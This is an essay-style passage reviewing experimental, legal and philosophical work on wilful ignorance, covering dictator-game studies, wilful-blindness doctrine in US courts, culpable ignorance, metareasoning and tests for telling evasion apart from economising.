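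### Meat, refugees and recycling

Much of the evidence from outside the laboratory concerns meat, because many people eat it despite doubts about how farmers treat the animals. In *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, Epperson and Gerster (2026) combined a laboratory experiment with data from university canteens. They found that ignorance about farming practices increases consumption of meat from intensive farming in both settings. People who preferred to avoid information about these practices, although it was free, responded particularly strongly when they saw it, but the response disappeared within two weeks.

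The strong response counts against the idea that people who avoid such evidence mostly don't care. If they didn't care, the information would not have affected what they ate. The strength of their response is more surprising, because dictators who stay ignorant are on average somewhat less generous than those who look. One possible reason is that the facts in a dictator game are new to everyone, whereas people willing to learn about farming may already have done so and changed their diet. The people who avoid the evidence would then have more left to change.

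The effect may have faded quickly because diners forgot what they saw, got used to it or found a new justification for eating as before. A person playing a one-off dictator game has to face the uncomfortable fact only once, but someone who eats in a canteen every day has many opportunities to put it out of mind.

Survey evidence also suggests that people avoid such information, but it is easier to explain in other ways. In a study of 1,000 people in Oklahoma by Bell, Norwood and Lusk, about a third admitted to being wilfully ignorant about pork production. A third also chose to look at a blank screen rather than a picture of how farms house pregnant hogs, according to Lusk's summary in *Willful Ignorance* (2017). Bell, Norwood and Lusk identified guilt as one motive, but some people may simply have expected an unpleasant picture, as they might with a photograph of surgery.

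It is less clear whether eating meat itself causes people to avoid information. Droz and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Appetite for Ignorance*, and Grossman and Hua describe the results as mixed and sensitive to the experimental design.

Grossman and Hua also count Freddi's work on the refugee crisis, *Do People Avoid Morally Relevant Information?* (2021), among the studies that document wilful ignorance in natural settings. News reading is useful evidence because people choose what to read without an experimenter watching. But they may skip a story about refugees because it bores or upsets them rather than because it might oblige them to help.

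Other field studies show people avoiding requests, which is related to avoiding information but not the same. Vu and Molho describe an experiment with machines that return the deposit on cans and bottles. People recycled less when the machines offered the option to donate the deposit to charity. In another study, shoppers avoided a mall entrance where they could see fundraisers. People in both studies avoided having to say no, whether to a person or a machine. They already knew what they would be asked, so they had no information to avoid.

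### What helps, and for how long

Measures that only inform people have a limited effect. On Vu and colleagues' averages, informing everyone would raise altruistic choices from 39% to 55%, leaving 45% of people still choosing selfishly. Lowering the cost of being fair could do more because, as van der Weele points out, it encourages fair choices directly and also makes people more willing to learn how their choices affect others.

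Making information the default has the strongest experimental support. In Grossman's experiment, it almost eliminated ignorance, and the approach does not depend on whether people were ignorant through carelessness or strategy. Asking people to decide whether they want the information is a milder version, and the evidence for it is good but less consistent. Small payments for looking also work, but someone has to fund them. Giving people more time is promising when they would otherwise have to hurry.

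Norm messages have weaker support because Hua's results differ from those of Serra-Garcia and Szech. Making people's decisions public is no more dependable. Vu and Molho report that publishing donation decisions online hardly affected donations in the 20-country study, although in a 42-country experiment, people cooperated more when others could see their decisions. Hua's idea of asking people to predict what others do could be tested properly and cheaply by randomly assigning people to make a prediction or not.

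In the SPSP article, Vu suggests as an idea for future research that less moralising might help, because people have less reason to avoid information that does not threaten their self-image. Vu also suggests making the ethical option the default, which does not require anyone to learn anything. In one experiment by Vu and colleagues, 25% of participants stayed with whichever default the experimenters had set. An ethical default could help recipients even when the people choosing remain ignorant, but only if whoever sets it knows which option is better.

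Almost all of this evidence comes from single-session studies, so it can't show whether people who have looked once will look again. Serra-Garcia and Szech found that ignorance persisted strongly across moral contexts, which is discouraging. The best evidence on duration is Epperson and Gerster's finding that the effect of information on meat consumption disappeared within two weeks.

Measures that change the choice itself may have longer-lasting effects than measures that rely on memory. A default applies every time someone chooses, while readers may forget a leaflet about farming as they learn other things. By this reasoning, a canteen that wants to change what people eat should put the farming conditions on the menu every day rather than run an annual information campaign, although diners might in time learn to ignore what the menu says about farming.

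## Does choosing not to know excuse what one then does?

A diner who reads about farming conditions on the menu every day can hardly claim not to know about them. Before the menu changed, the diner could have said "I didn't know", perhaps truthfully. It is a moral question whether this is a good excuse for someone who could easily have found out, and no experiment can settle it. Experiments can show whether other people accept the excuse, and they seem to accept it in part.

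### How other people judge it

Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014), in *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, added a third party to the dictator game, who saw what the dictator had done and the resulting payoffs and could then punish the dictator. Ignorance partly excused dictators who caused an unfair outcome. Third parties punished them less than dictators who had knowingly caused the same outcome. When the outcome was fair, however, third parties punished dictators who had stayed ignorant more than those who had informed themselves.

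According to Bartling and colleagues, this pattern fits models in which people judge fairness both by the chances a choice gave everyone (ex ante fairness) and by what everyone ended up with (ex post fairness). An invented scale shows how this works with the 2007 payoffs. Suppose a third party gives 50 points of punishment if option A actually hurt the recipient, and up to 50 more in proportion to how likely the harm was, as far as the dictator knew. Dictators who take A then receive these punishments:

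| Dictator who takes A | Conflict state | Aligned state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked first | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Did not look | 75 | 25 | 50 |

On this scale, a selfish dictator gains nothing on average by staying ignorant. Ignorance only makes the punishment less variable. It would help if third parties' leniency towards ignorant dictators in the conflict state outweighed their harshness in the aligned state. It would help most if they punished only harm done knowingly, because an ignorant dictator would then never be punished, while one who looked and took A would still average 50 points of punishment. This also matters when choosing penalties for an AI agent in training.

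Bartling and colleagues conclude that third parties punish the refusal to look in its own right. But the invented scale produces the same pattern with no penalty for refusing. It penalises the risk of taking A blindly, and a dictator who couldn't have looked would have imposed the same risk. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare people who chose ignorance with people who had no way to find out.

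*A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews studies showing that when someone could have found out but chose not to, people blame them more than someone who was unintentionally ignorant and less than someone who knew. Choosing to stay ignorant therefore seems to attract blame of its own.

The review suggests that the extra blame comes from what observers infer about the person. They may suspect that someone who avoids a fact already has a fair idea of it. Even children judge that a person who turns down an easy chance to learn something must already know it. Observers may also think that the person would have done the same thing with full knowledge. In one study, participants read about a chief executive who launched a harmful product. If he had deliberately avoided learning about the harm, they thought it more likely that he would have launched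 the product even if he had known. Observers also draw conclusions about character. In another study, people expected wilfully ignorant defendants to steal when given the chance to divide some money, but expected unsuspecting defendants to share it equally.

Such inferences are often reasonable, because outsiders can't see what a company's executives suspected and have to guess from what they failed to check. When Mark Zuckerberg admitted to Congress in 2018 that Facebook should have known that the firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data, a senator called the company's ignorance "willful blindness".

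In the dictator game, though, the same inferences would often be wrong. Dictators can't secretly know which payoff table applies, because chance selects it. And based on the averages from Vu and colleagues' meta-analysis, about 45% of those who stay ignorant would have chosen altruistically had they known. Many were probably inattentive. Observers do respond to better information on these points. When the researchers told participants what the executive would have done with full knowledge, participants cared less whether his ignorance was deliberate. Kirfel and colleagues also report that people blame the wilfully ignorant less when finding out would have been burdensome, and hold ignorant people less responsible if they had shown a wish to know.

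### Wilful blindness in law

Some crimes require the defendant to have known a particular fact, such as that a car contained drugs. Courts have had to decide whether defendants who deliberately avoided learning the fact can be convicted. *United States v. Jewell* (Browning, 1976), decided by the federal appeals court for the western United States, the Ninth Circuit, concerned a man who drove into the country with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. A stranger in Mexico had offered him $100 to take the car across the border, and he testified that he didn't know the marijuana was there. The jury could have concluded that he was lying, or that he knew about the compartment, had good reason to think it contained marijuana, and deliberately avoided finding out. The majority held that a defendant who avoids finding out in this way counts as knowing.

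In a later case, the Ninth Circuit restated the rule from Jewell that a defendant who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless the defendant actually believes that it doesn't exist.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011) concerned a copied deep fryer. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a fryer made by the firm SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The fryer had no U.S. patent markings because it was made for a foreign market. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it had the right to sell its version, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying that Pentalpha's fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

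SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe its patent, which the law forbids only if the inducer knows that they are infringing. By eight votes to one, the Court held that wilful blindness could take the place of that knowledge. It set two conditions:

1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that the fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

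The Court distinguished a defendant who actively avoids knowing from a reckless one, who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from a negligent one, who should have known of the risk but didn't. The lower court had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. The National Law Review's *Actual Knowledge an Element of § 271(B) Inducement* explains that this standard was too weak because it did not require active efforts to avoid knowing.

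The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that before this ruling the Court had never held that wilful blindness could substitute for actual knowledge, and that the new standard might apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. The Court reasoned that people who blind themselves are "just as culpable" as people who know, as quoted in Day Pitney's *The Supreme Court Retools the Test for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011). Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that wilful blindness is not knowledge. He had also dissented in Jewell as an appeals judge.

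### The legal test and the unclicked button

Dictators in the 2007 game break no law by taking the extra dollar, but the Supreme Court's conditions are still a useful test of how close their ignorance comes to knowledge. The first condition, "high probability", fits poorly because the instructions put the chance of harm at exactly 50%. The courts have not set a number for it, but the Supreme Court was describing a person "who can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts", and a dictator who has been told that the odds are even is not close to knowing which table applies.

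It is less clear whether leaving a button alone is a "deliberate action". The Ninth Circuit (2016) allowed a jury to treat a failure to ask questions as deliberate ignorance. Strangers had offered the defendant $200 to unload unidentified cargo from a boat, and he had ridden for hours in a van to a deserted beach at midnight while people around him discussed unloading marijuana. The ruling is not binding precedent, and the cargo was much easier to guess than the payoffs in the experiment, but it suggests that a person can meet the second condition by deliberately doing nothing. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, excludes defendants who were "simply negligent, careless, or foolish", so it would exclude dictators who hurried past the button.

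Later experiments meet the second condition more clearly. Some of Larson and Capra's dictators opened a folder labelled as containing no information, and some of Grossman and van der Weele's paid fifty cents not to know. But in those experiments too, the chance of harm was 50%.

An experimenter could meet the first condition by making the conflict state likely, say nine times in ten. But people seem to avoid information more when harm is unlikely, so strategic ignorance may be most common where the legal doctrine applies least. Most dictators who notice the button and choose A without clicking it are closer to a reckless defendant, who knows of a risk and takes it anyway.

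A person's reason for avoiding the truth also matters little in law. In the Ninth Circuit, the government need not prove that the defendant avoided the truth in order to have a defence against prosecution. So it would not matter whether the dictator in a dictator game was protecting their self-image or avoiding feelings of guilt. However, a judge may tell jurors that they can find the avoidance was not deliberate if the defendant failed to investigate out of concern for their own safety.

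### Refusing to look and taking the money

Unlike a court's verdict, moral blame comes in degrees, and a person may deserve it for more than one act. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith distinguished the "benighting act", which leaves a person ignorant, from the wrongful act they later do in ignorance. In one of her examples, a doctor fails to keep up with the medical journals and so gives a premature baby too much oxygen, which damages its sight.

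One view is that the doctor is to blame only for neglecting the journals. When he treats the baby, he is trying to help it and does not know that the oxygen is dangerous. His motives at that moment are no worse than those of a well-read colleague. On Smith's account, a person is to blame for a wrongful act only if it comes from an objectionable set of desires and aversions. Another doctor who neglected the same journals but never had to treat a premature baby seems luckier than the first, but no better as a person.

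The opposing view is that the doctor is also to blame for the treatment, because ignorance that was his own fault can't excuse what he did. Otherwise, it seems, people could excuse themselves in advance by arranging to be ignorant. But someone who holds the first view can still blame people for arranging their ignorance, and blame them more if they knew what might result. People on both sides might even agree on how much blame the doctor deserves and disagree only about what he deserves it for.

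They are harder to reconcile when the same neglect has different results. If all the blame belongs to the neglect, the doctor who never treated a premature baby is as blameworthy as the one who harmed his patient. Likewise, a dictator who refuses to look and takes A would be equally to blame in either state. In Bartling and colleagues' experiment, third parties' punishments of ignorant dictators depended on the outcome as well as on the refusal to look, but people may be wrong to punish bad luck.

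An ignorant dictator who has understood the instructions also differs from Smith's doctor in knowingly taking a risk. The doctor doesn't realise, when he treats the baby, that he is missing anything, whereas the dictator knows that A has an even chance of costing another person four dollars and that one click would show whether it will. The dictator could therefore be to blame for choosing A even if the doctor is to blame only for neglecting his journals.

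In Exley and Kessler's single-screen version of the experiment, a dictator who pressed A refused the information and took the money with the same click, so the two acts can't be separated.

### When ignorance is as bad as knowledge

If people were right to blame the wilfully ignorant less in the studies that Kirfel and colleagues review, the Supreme Court's claim that the wilfully blind are just as culpable as people who know is too strong as a general rule. Some legal theorists and philosophers cited in the review would restrict the claim to people who would have done the same thing had they known. Ignorant dictators who would have chosen altruistically would then be less culpable than people who knowingly take the money.

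The counterfactual test is, oddly, more lenient with a dictator who avoids information strategically than with one who is indifferent. In the earlier model, a dictator who cares slightly about the recipient and is prone to guilt (*w* = 0.1, *c* = 1) avoids the payoff table because seeing it would make them give up the dollar. A dictator who cares about nobody and feels no guilt doesn't look because the answer would make no difference. The test treats this second dictator as if they knew.

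There is some reason to judge the guilt-prone dictator less harshly than an indifferent one, because their conscience would have stopped them if they had known the facts. But they foresaw this and avoided the information so that it wouldn't. Someone could reasonably think this just as bad as indifference, or worse. The test fairly measures how much a person is willing to do for others once they know the facts, but it doesn't account for how they came not to know them.

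The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch puts more weight on the failure to find out. He argues that people have a duty to inform themselves reasonably before doing something that may be harmful. Someone who suspects harm and goes ahead is already reckless, which is ordinarily less culpable than acting with knowledge. In Sarch's view, wilful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge when the breach of the duty to find out is serious enough to make up the difference.

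The seriousness of a breach would plausibly depend on how easy it was to find out, how much harm was at stake and the person's reason for not finding out. A driver who leaves a hidden compartment shut because he is afraid of the smugglers has a much better reason than one who wants to be able to deny everything. For both of the dictators above, finding out was free and the same four dollars were at stake, so a duty-based account has less reason to favour the strategic one. The small sum doesn't make their ignorance any more excusable compared with knowledge, because someone who takes the money knowingly does no more harm.

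### The obligation to find out

The duty to inquire needs limits, since nobody can investigate everything. The duty Spiekermann defends covers only evidence that is easy to obtain and would raise the expected moral value of what "a reasonable and well-meaning agent" does.

If every dollar counts equally, whoever receives it, the options in the 2007 game are worth the same as when one person receives both payments:

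| Choice | Conflict state | Aligned state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A without looking | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| Take B without looking | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Look, then take the better option | 10 (B) | 11 (A) | 10.5 |

A well-meaning dictator can therefore do $1.50 more good on average by clicking to look. The exact gain depends on how much the recipient's money matters morally compared with the dictator's, but there is some gain as long as a dollar for the recipient matters more than 25 cents for the dictator.

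Spiekermann's standard depends on what a well-meaning person could do with the evidence, so it applies equally to everyone who can press the button. If the obligation depended on what people would actually do with the evidence, the most selfish would have the least reason to look, because information about the recipient's payoffs is of no use to a dictator who will take A regardless.

His justification is moral and prudential, and doesn't assume a general duty to hold true beliefs or base them on evidence. If A were better for both people in each table, a dictator wouldn't be obliged to find out which table applied.

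People may be conveniently ignorant of what morality requires, which Spiekermann calls "norm-facts", as well as of the consequences of their choices, which he calls "action-facts". He describes an experiment by Konow in which both members of each pair stuffed the same number of envelopes, and one of them, the "dictator", then divided the pair's total earnings. The experimenter credited the dictators with more money per envelope and made it clear that the difference was arbitrary. The dictators kept 59% of the total on average. Afterwards, they divided money between two strangers who had the same unequal credits, and had nothing to gain from the decision. They still gave more to the stranger with the higher credit, whereas people who had not first divided money for themselves split it equally.

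Spiekermann takes this to mean that some of the dictators had convinced themselves of a norm that suited them, although he allows that they may simply have identified with the stranger in their former position. If he is right, people who sincerely believe that fairness demands little when harm is uncertain, as in the norm-based explanation of ignorance, are not fully excused, because they can be at fault for how they came to believe it. Observers seem to partly agree. In a study that Kirfel and colleagues review, the more public and generally known people thought a rule was, the less readily they accepted ignorance of it as an excuse.

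### Can avoiding evidence make an act right?

A doctor who prescribes a drug that all the evidence shows to be safe seems to act rightly, even if the patient turns out to have an undetectable allergy. Many philosophers therefore hold that, in at least one important sense, whether an act is right depends on the agent's evidence. This view seems to offer the ignorant dictator a way out. Using the values in the table above, the argument runs as follows:

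1. An act is right if no alternative has a higher expected moral value on the evidence the agent has at the time.
2. For a dictator who hasn't looked, A is worth 9 and B is worth 8, so A is right.
3. For a dictator who has looked and found the conflict state, A is worth 7 and B is worth 10, so A is wrong.
4. A dictator in the conflict state can therefore make A right by not looking.

One response is to reject the first step and judge acts by the facts alone. Choosing A would then be wrong in the conflict state, whatever the dictator knew. But the doctor would also have acted wrongly, and if two dictators did the same thing for the same reasons, a coin flip could make one right and the other wrong. Nobody could use this standard to decide what to do before knowing the facts.

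A better reply keeps the first step and applies it to the refusal to look. Declining to click is an act, and the dictator has enough evidence to judge it at the time. Looking and then taking the better option is worth 10.5, while the best option without looking is worth 9. Declining is therefore wrong on the dictator's own evidence. Good's theorem, with moral value in place of personal utility, extends the point to any free evidence that might change which act is best, so a person who avoids such evidence still does something wrong.

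In the original game, the reply also applies to taking A. The second step of the argument leaves out the option of pressing the button to look, which was available until the dictator chose and was worth more than taking A immediately. By the evidence-based standard, taking A without looking was wrong, even though it was better than taking B.

The later choice is harder to assess in Larson and Capra's experiment, because dictators could open only one folder. Those who chose the uninformative folder could no longer find out how their choice would affect the other person. They still had to choose between A and B, and A was better on the evidence they had. It seems odd to call choosing A wrong when it is hard to say what they should have done instead.

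The most plausible view is that the refusal was wrong and that taking A afterwards was the right choice between the remaining options. The dictator may still be to blame for taking A. If they refused to look so that they could take it with a clear conscience, taking it completes a plan that was wrong from the start. And if they learn the next day that the recipient received only one dollar, they may still owe the recipient money, even though A was the better choice on the evidence they had.

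A wholly selfish dictator might object that looking would have been worth only 9 in their case, not 10.5, because they would have taken A whatever they saw. Not looking was also worth 9. If that is the right comparison, the most selfish dictators did nothing wrong by refusing to look, and in the folder version they did nothing wrong afterwards either.

It sometimes makes sense to take one's own predictable failings into account. A reviewer who could write an excellent review, but knows they will never finish it, should probably turn the job down so that someone else can do it. Turning down the job helps someone, but refusing to look in the dictator game does not. The dictator could have looked and then chosen well, and being unwilling to do so is a poor reason to excuse them.

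The reply applies less well to people who never noticed there was anything to find out. It assumes that the agent had evidence that looking mattered and decided not to look, and an inattentive participant may never have made such a decision. They might still be to blame for reading carelessly when someone else's money was at stake. But more than half of the participants in Exley and Kessler's self/self control failed to look, so much of this carelessness can't be due to a lack of concern for other people.

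## When is it reasonable not to look, or not to think further?

Nobody can check every consequence of everything they do. Investigating every product on a long shopping list would take too long, and most of the answers would not change what the shopper bought. People can also have good reasons to avoid information that is easy to get, such as wanting to stay impartial. But someone who is avoiding an unwelcome answer can give the same reasons, so we need a way to tell these cases apart.

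### What more thinking is worth

Good's theorem treats both looking and thinking as free. Good was also the first to apply decision theory to the question of how long a machine should think about a hard problem. Researchers call this kind of reasoning about reasoning "metareasoning". In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the improvement it can be expected to make in the chosen act, minus the cost of thinking:

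VOC(*c*) = E[U(*a*₁) − U(*a*₀)] − cost(*c*)

Here *c* is a piece of thinking, *a*₀ is the act the agent would choose without it, *a*₁ is the act the agent would choose after it, and E is the expected value. The formula has the same form as the value of information, but thinking brings in no new facts and only works out what the known facts imply. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter of the book, lists two cases in which a computation isn't worth doing: the time it takes outweighs the gain, or it can't change the choice.

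Suppose Maria delivers meals to housebound people. She knows their addresses and mealtimes but hasn't worked out the best order in which to visit them. She thinks there is a 10% chance that fifteen minutes of planning the evening before would reveal an order that spares one person a thirty-minute wait. Planning would therefore save an expected 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes of waiting and take 15 minutes of her time. If her minutes count the same as theirs, she should keep to her usual order.

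If this person is diabetic and a late meal would be dangerous, Maria might consider the danger as bad as 600 minutes of waiting. Planning is then worth 0.1 × 600 − 15 = 45 minutes, so she should do it. But if she finds nothing in the first fifteen minutes, and the chance that another fifteen would help is only 2%, continuing is worth 0.02 × 600 − 15 = −3 minutes, so she should stop.

Estimating these numbers also takes thought, so Maria could ask how long to spend on that too. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studied how much of a limited budget to spend on deciding how to think. In practice, an agent needs a shortcut, such as judging each step of thinking as if it were the last. This shortcut can fail when only several steps together would change the choice. Maria might switch to a new order only after working out both that the diabetic client's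 meal will be late and that another client can wait. Neither calculation would change her plan by itself, so both seem worthless and she may do neither.

### Ignorance that protects a judgement

Hiding an author's name from the reviewers of a paper is meant to stop them from using it badly, not to save them effort. In *Homo Ignorans*, Hertwig and Engel (2016) include impartiality among the uses of deliberate ignorance. In *Blinding to Remove Biases in Science and Society*, MacCoun (2020) writes that blinding aims for validity in data analysis, fairness in the job market, and both in scientific peer review. He considers it appropriate when people would otherwise give the hidden fact too much weight.

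Good's theorem allows for this, because it assumes that people will use what they learn correctly. Suppose that papers by well-known authors deserve, on average, one point more than a reviewer would give them from the text alone. A reviewer who knows the name and adds five points is wrong by four, while one who doesn't know it is wrong by only one. A reviewer who would add a point and a half should see the name, because the error would then be only half a point. If accuracy is all that matters, blinding helps only when the reviewer would add more than twice the right amount or move the score in the wrong direction. Fairness can justify blinding even when the hidden fact would improve accuracy, because an employer may have no right to judge an applicant by it.

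Sometimes people can keep a fact from biasing their judgement by learning it later. *First Show Me the Money* (Moradi and Nesterov, 2017) describes an experiment by Gneezy and colleagues in which advisers recommended one of two financial lotteries and earned a commission on one of them. Advisers who knew about the commission from the start favoured that lottery, but those who learned about it only after examining both lotteries did not. Similarly, a doctor could examine the patient before finding out which drug company pays a bonus.

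### Not looking at one's own pay

Some people may avoid information to stay generous. Moradi and Nesterov tested this at the Technical University of Berlin by reversing the usual game. Dictators could see that option A would give the recipient €1 and option B would give €5, but not which option would pay the dictator €6 and which would pay €5. They could find out with a free click. Of 89 dictators, 31 (35%) didn't look, and 26 of those chose B, the better option for the recipient. In *Close your eyes and be nice* (2017), Kandul and Ritov used a similar game and also found that a "non-trivial fraction" of participants left their own payoffs hidden and chose what was best for others.

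These dictators may have had no use for the information, which is a simpler explanation than fear that seeing a larger payment would tempt them. For a dictator who hasn't looked, A and B both pay €5.50 on average, so anyone who cares about the recipient at all would naturally choose B. Looking is useful only to people who would switch to A if it paid more. With the utility function used earlier, looking is worth 0.5 − 2*w* to a dictator with *w* below 0.25, and nothing to anyone more generous. Under full information, 71% of Moradi and Nesterov's dictators gave up the extra euro. That is twice the share who didn't look in the reversed game, so generous people with no use for the information could account for all of the ignorance.

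Hiding the dictators' own pay also didn't make them more generous as a group. When the recipient's interests conflicted with theirs, 12 of 44 (27%) chose the selfish option, compared with 29% under full information. Hiding the recipient's pay instead doubled the selfish share, to 25 of 43 (58%). Some dictators probably also stayed ignorant out of carelessness. Five of the 31 who didn't look chose A, which gained them nothing on average and cost the recipient four euros. If those five were clicking at random, about five others probably chose B at random too.

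In another version of the experiment, dictators had to decide whether to reveal the recipient's payoffs before they knew which option paid them more. Only 14 of 89 (16%) stayed ignorant, compared with 30 of 88 (34%) in the usual order, and the share who chose selfishly in the conflict state fell to 14 of 42 (33%). This suggests that people inquire more impartially if they decide what to check before they know which answer they want. A far-sighted dictator would have had the same reason to avoid the information in both versions, since they were going to learn their own payoffs anyway.

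The order effect is uncertain, however. The abstract of *Moral Wiggle Room Reverted* (Moradi and Nesterov, 2018) reports the opposite, that dictators avoid information more when they do not yet know which option serves their own interests. It favors attention as the explanation, whereas the 2017 draft proposed that the payoffs people see first make them temporarily more selfish or more generous.

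### Cooperating without counting the cost

People also avoid learning how much a favor will demand of them because asking can look bad. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) give the example of a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, and who seems more reliable than one who first asks how many pages it has. They explain this with a model they call the envelope game, which is unrelated to Serra-Garcia and Szech's donation experiment of the same name.

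In each round, an envelope contains the amount that the first player could gain by letting the second player down. The first player can open it or not, and then cooperates or defects. The second player sees whether the first player looked and what they did, and decides whether to continue the relationship. Here is an example with invented numbers:

- Cooperation is worth 1 to each player per round, and a relationship that continues has an 80% chance of reaching another round. Lasting cooperation is therefore worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 to each of them.
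- Defection gains the first player 2 in nine rounds out of ten and 20 in the tenth, an average of 3.8. It costs the second player 10.

A first player who looks and finds 20 will take it, because 20 is more than the 5 they would get by continuing to cooperate. The second player would lose an average of 0.1 per round (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1) by staying with someone who cooperates only when the temptation is small, so they leave anyone who looks. Once looking ends the relationship, the most the first player can expect from defecting is 3.8, which is less than 5. They do better to cooperate without opening the envelope, even though they sometimes miss a gain of 20.

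Cooperation with looking is generally stable only if the relationship is worth at least as much as the largest temptation, while cooperation without looking requires it to be worth only as much as the average temptation. Players don't need to work this out. In Hoffman and colleagues' simulations, where successful strategies spread through a population, cooperation without looking could emerge from random starting points. Cooperation without looking does require that people can't look in secret, which the researchers consider realistic because hesitation and questions often reveal that a person is looking.

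Leaving the envelope shut is almost the reverse of what the dictators did in 2007. The player avoids learning how much they themselves would lose, whereas the dictators who left the button alone avoided learning how much the recipient would lose. Hoffman and colleagues draw the same distinction for politicians, saying that voters want them to think carefully about how many people a war would kill, but not about how it would affect their own chances of re-election.

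Refusing to weigh the downsides of a choice can still harm people outside the relationship. Hoffman and colleagues argue that bans on taboo trade-offs, such as the ban on euthanasia, are bad for society because their advocates gain trust while other people bear the harm. In the signalling model in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, people may contribute to a joint effort that benefits nobody, because contributing earns them trust. So being admired for not looking doesn't show that someone was right not to look.

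The experimental evidence for the theory is mixed. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016) reports two experiments in which people were more likely to cooperate without weighing the cost when others could observe how they decided. Those who cooperated this way were also more trustworthy. The effect of observers matters because people might otherwise be avoiding the calculation just to save effort, since someone who would help at any likely cost doesn't need to know it.

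However, *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) repeated 26 online experiments with much larger samples, and only 14 replicated. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, lists this study among the failures. The project tested one result from each paper, so the failure doesn't settle whether the paper's other findings hold.

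### A test for evasion

The formula for the value of computation suggests how to recognise someone who is only economising. They decline to look because looking isn't worth the time, effort or money. If it required none of these, they would look whenever doing so might improve their choice. An evasive person would still decline, because the answer might oblige them to give up what they want.

A second check is to change what the answer could do. An evasive person should look readily if they already think they must not do what they want and the answer could only permit it. Both checks follow from Rabin's contrast between people who care about harm and people who follow a rule about it. In the earlier example, the pleasure was worth 0.4, the harm 1, and the rule allowed at most a 40% chance of harm. If looking settles for certain whether the act is harmful, it is worth the following amounts:

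| Person | 30% chance of harm: the answer could forbid the act | 70% chance of harm: the answer could permit the act |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about harm | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Follows the rule | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| Indifferent to harm | 0 | 0 |

For example, the first entry comes from comparing going ahead without looking (0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1) with looking and going ahead only if the act is harmless (0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28).

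If looking costs 0.2, nobody in the table looks in either case, so an experimenter can't infer their motives from their behaviour. If it costs 0.15, the person who cares looks when the answer could rule out the act but not when it could allow it, which is the opposite of evasion. The rule-follower stands out only when looking is free or nearly free, as the one person who looks in the second case and refuses to look in the first. An experimenter could make the comparison fairer by lowering the chance of harm in the second case to 55%. Looking would then be worth 0.18 in both cases to the person who cares, so a small cost would discourage them equally in each. This design would work for both people and language models.

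The second check is needed because indifferent and inattentive people may also ignore free information, as many did in Exley and Kessler's self/self control. Careless people should look about equally often in both columns, whereas evasive people should look much more often in the second. Grossman and Hua report evidence that people behave as the second check assumes. In several studies, including some that used tasks other than the 2007 game, people sought information more when it was less likely to add to their sense of obligation.

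Making it easier to look can also make refusing to look more obvious, so Grossman's experiment with defaults can't show whether dictators looked because it took no effort or because they disliked having to ask not to know. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to make looking easier without making refusal more obvious.

A reviewer who doesn't want to know an author's name also fails the first check, though not because the name might keep them from giving the verdict they want. One way to distinguish this reviewer from someone avoiding an obligation is to ask whether they would let someone else use the information properly. An impartial reviewer wouldn't mind an editor knowing the names and checking for conflicts of interest. But a dictator-game player who is avoiding an obligation would object to a computer that looked at the payoff table and always picked the fairer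 option, because it would cost them a dollar half the time.

### Mixed motives and biased estimates

People can be both busy and reluctant to know. Suppose that the better order would require Maria to start with the diabetic client, who is often rude to her. Planning has a 10% chance of preventing harm worth 600 minutes, so she should be willing to spend up to an hour on it. Because she dreads the answer, she will spend at most twenty minutes. She will still plan if it takes fifteen minutes, and she is right not to if it takes ninety. Her reluctance leads her to decide wrongly only when planning would take between twenty minutes and an hour. Evasion is therefore a matter of degree, and one can measure it by how much less time someone will spend on an answer they dread than on an equally useful one they don't.

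Jarke-Neuert and Lohse's experiment also shows why it can be hard to tell one person's motives for not looking. Time pressure raised the ignorance rate by 32 percentage points, so about a third of the hurried participants would probably have looked if they had had more time. But someone who observed only the hurried group could not have told which participants these were.

The first check is most likely to fail when reluctance distorts the estimate of the time required. Planning would take Maria fifteen minutes, but she might convince herself that it would take sixty-five. By her figures, planning would then lose her five minutes on balance (60 − 65 = −5). Yet she could still sincerely say that she would plan if it took no time. The check should therefore use the actual time required, or an estimate by someone who doesn't mind what the answer is. If Maria keeps a record, she can also compare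 her estimates with how long planning took, and see whether she overestimates more when she dreads the result.

She might instead underestimate the chance that planning will help, putting it at 2% rather than 10%, so that fifteen minutes of planning again seems not worth it. This mistake is harder to expose, because one evening when planning would have helped doesn't prove that 2% was too low. It would take many such evenings to show a bias. It is unclear how often people make this sort of self-serving error. Rabin's theory predicts that people will interpret evidence in their own favour, but Hua found no sign that dictators exaggerated how many others stay ignorant to excuse themselves.

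Unlike looking, thinking always takes some effort, because even a short calculation takes time. One way to test whether effort is what puts Maria off is to have somebody else do the work and offer her the finished plan. If she reads it, the effort was probably what put her off. If she leaves it unopened, but would gladly read a plan that might let her skip the rude client, the effort was not her main reason.

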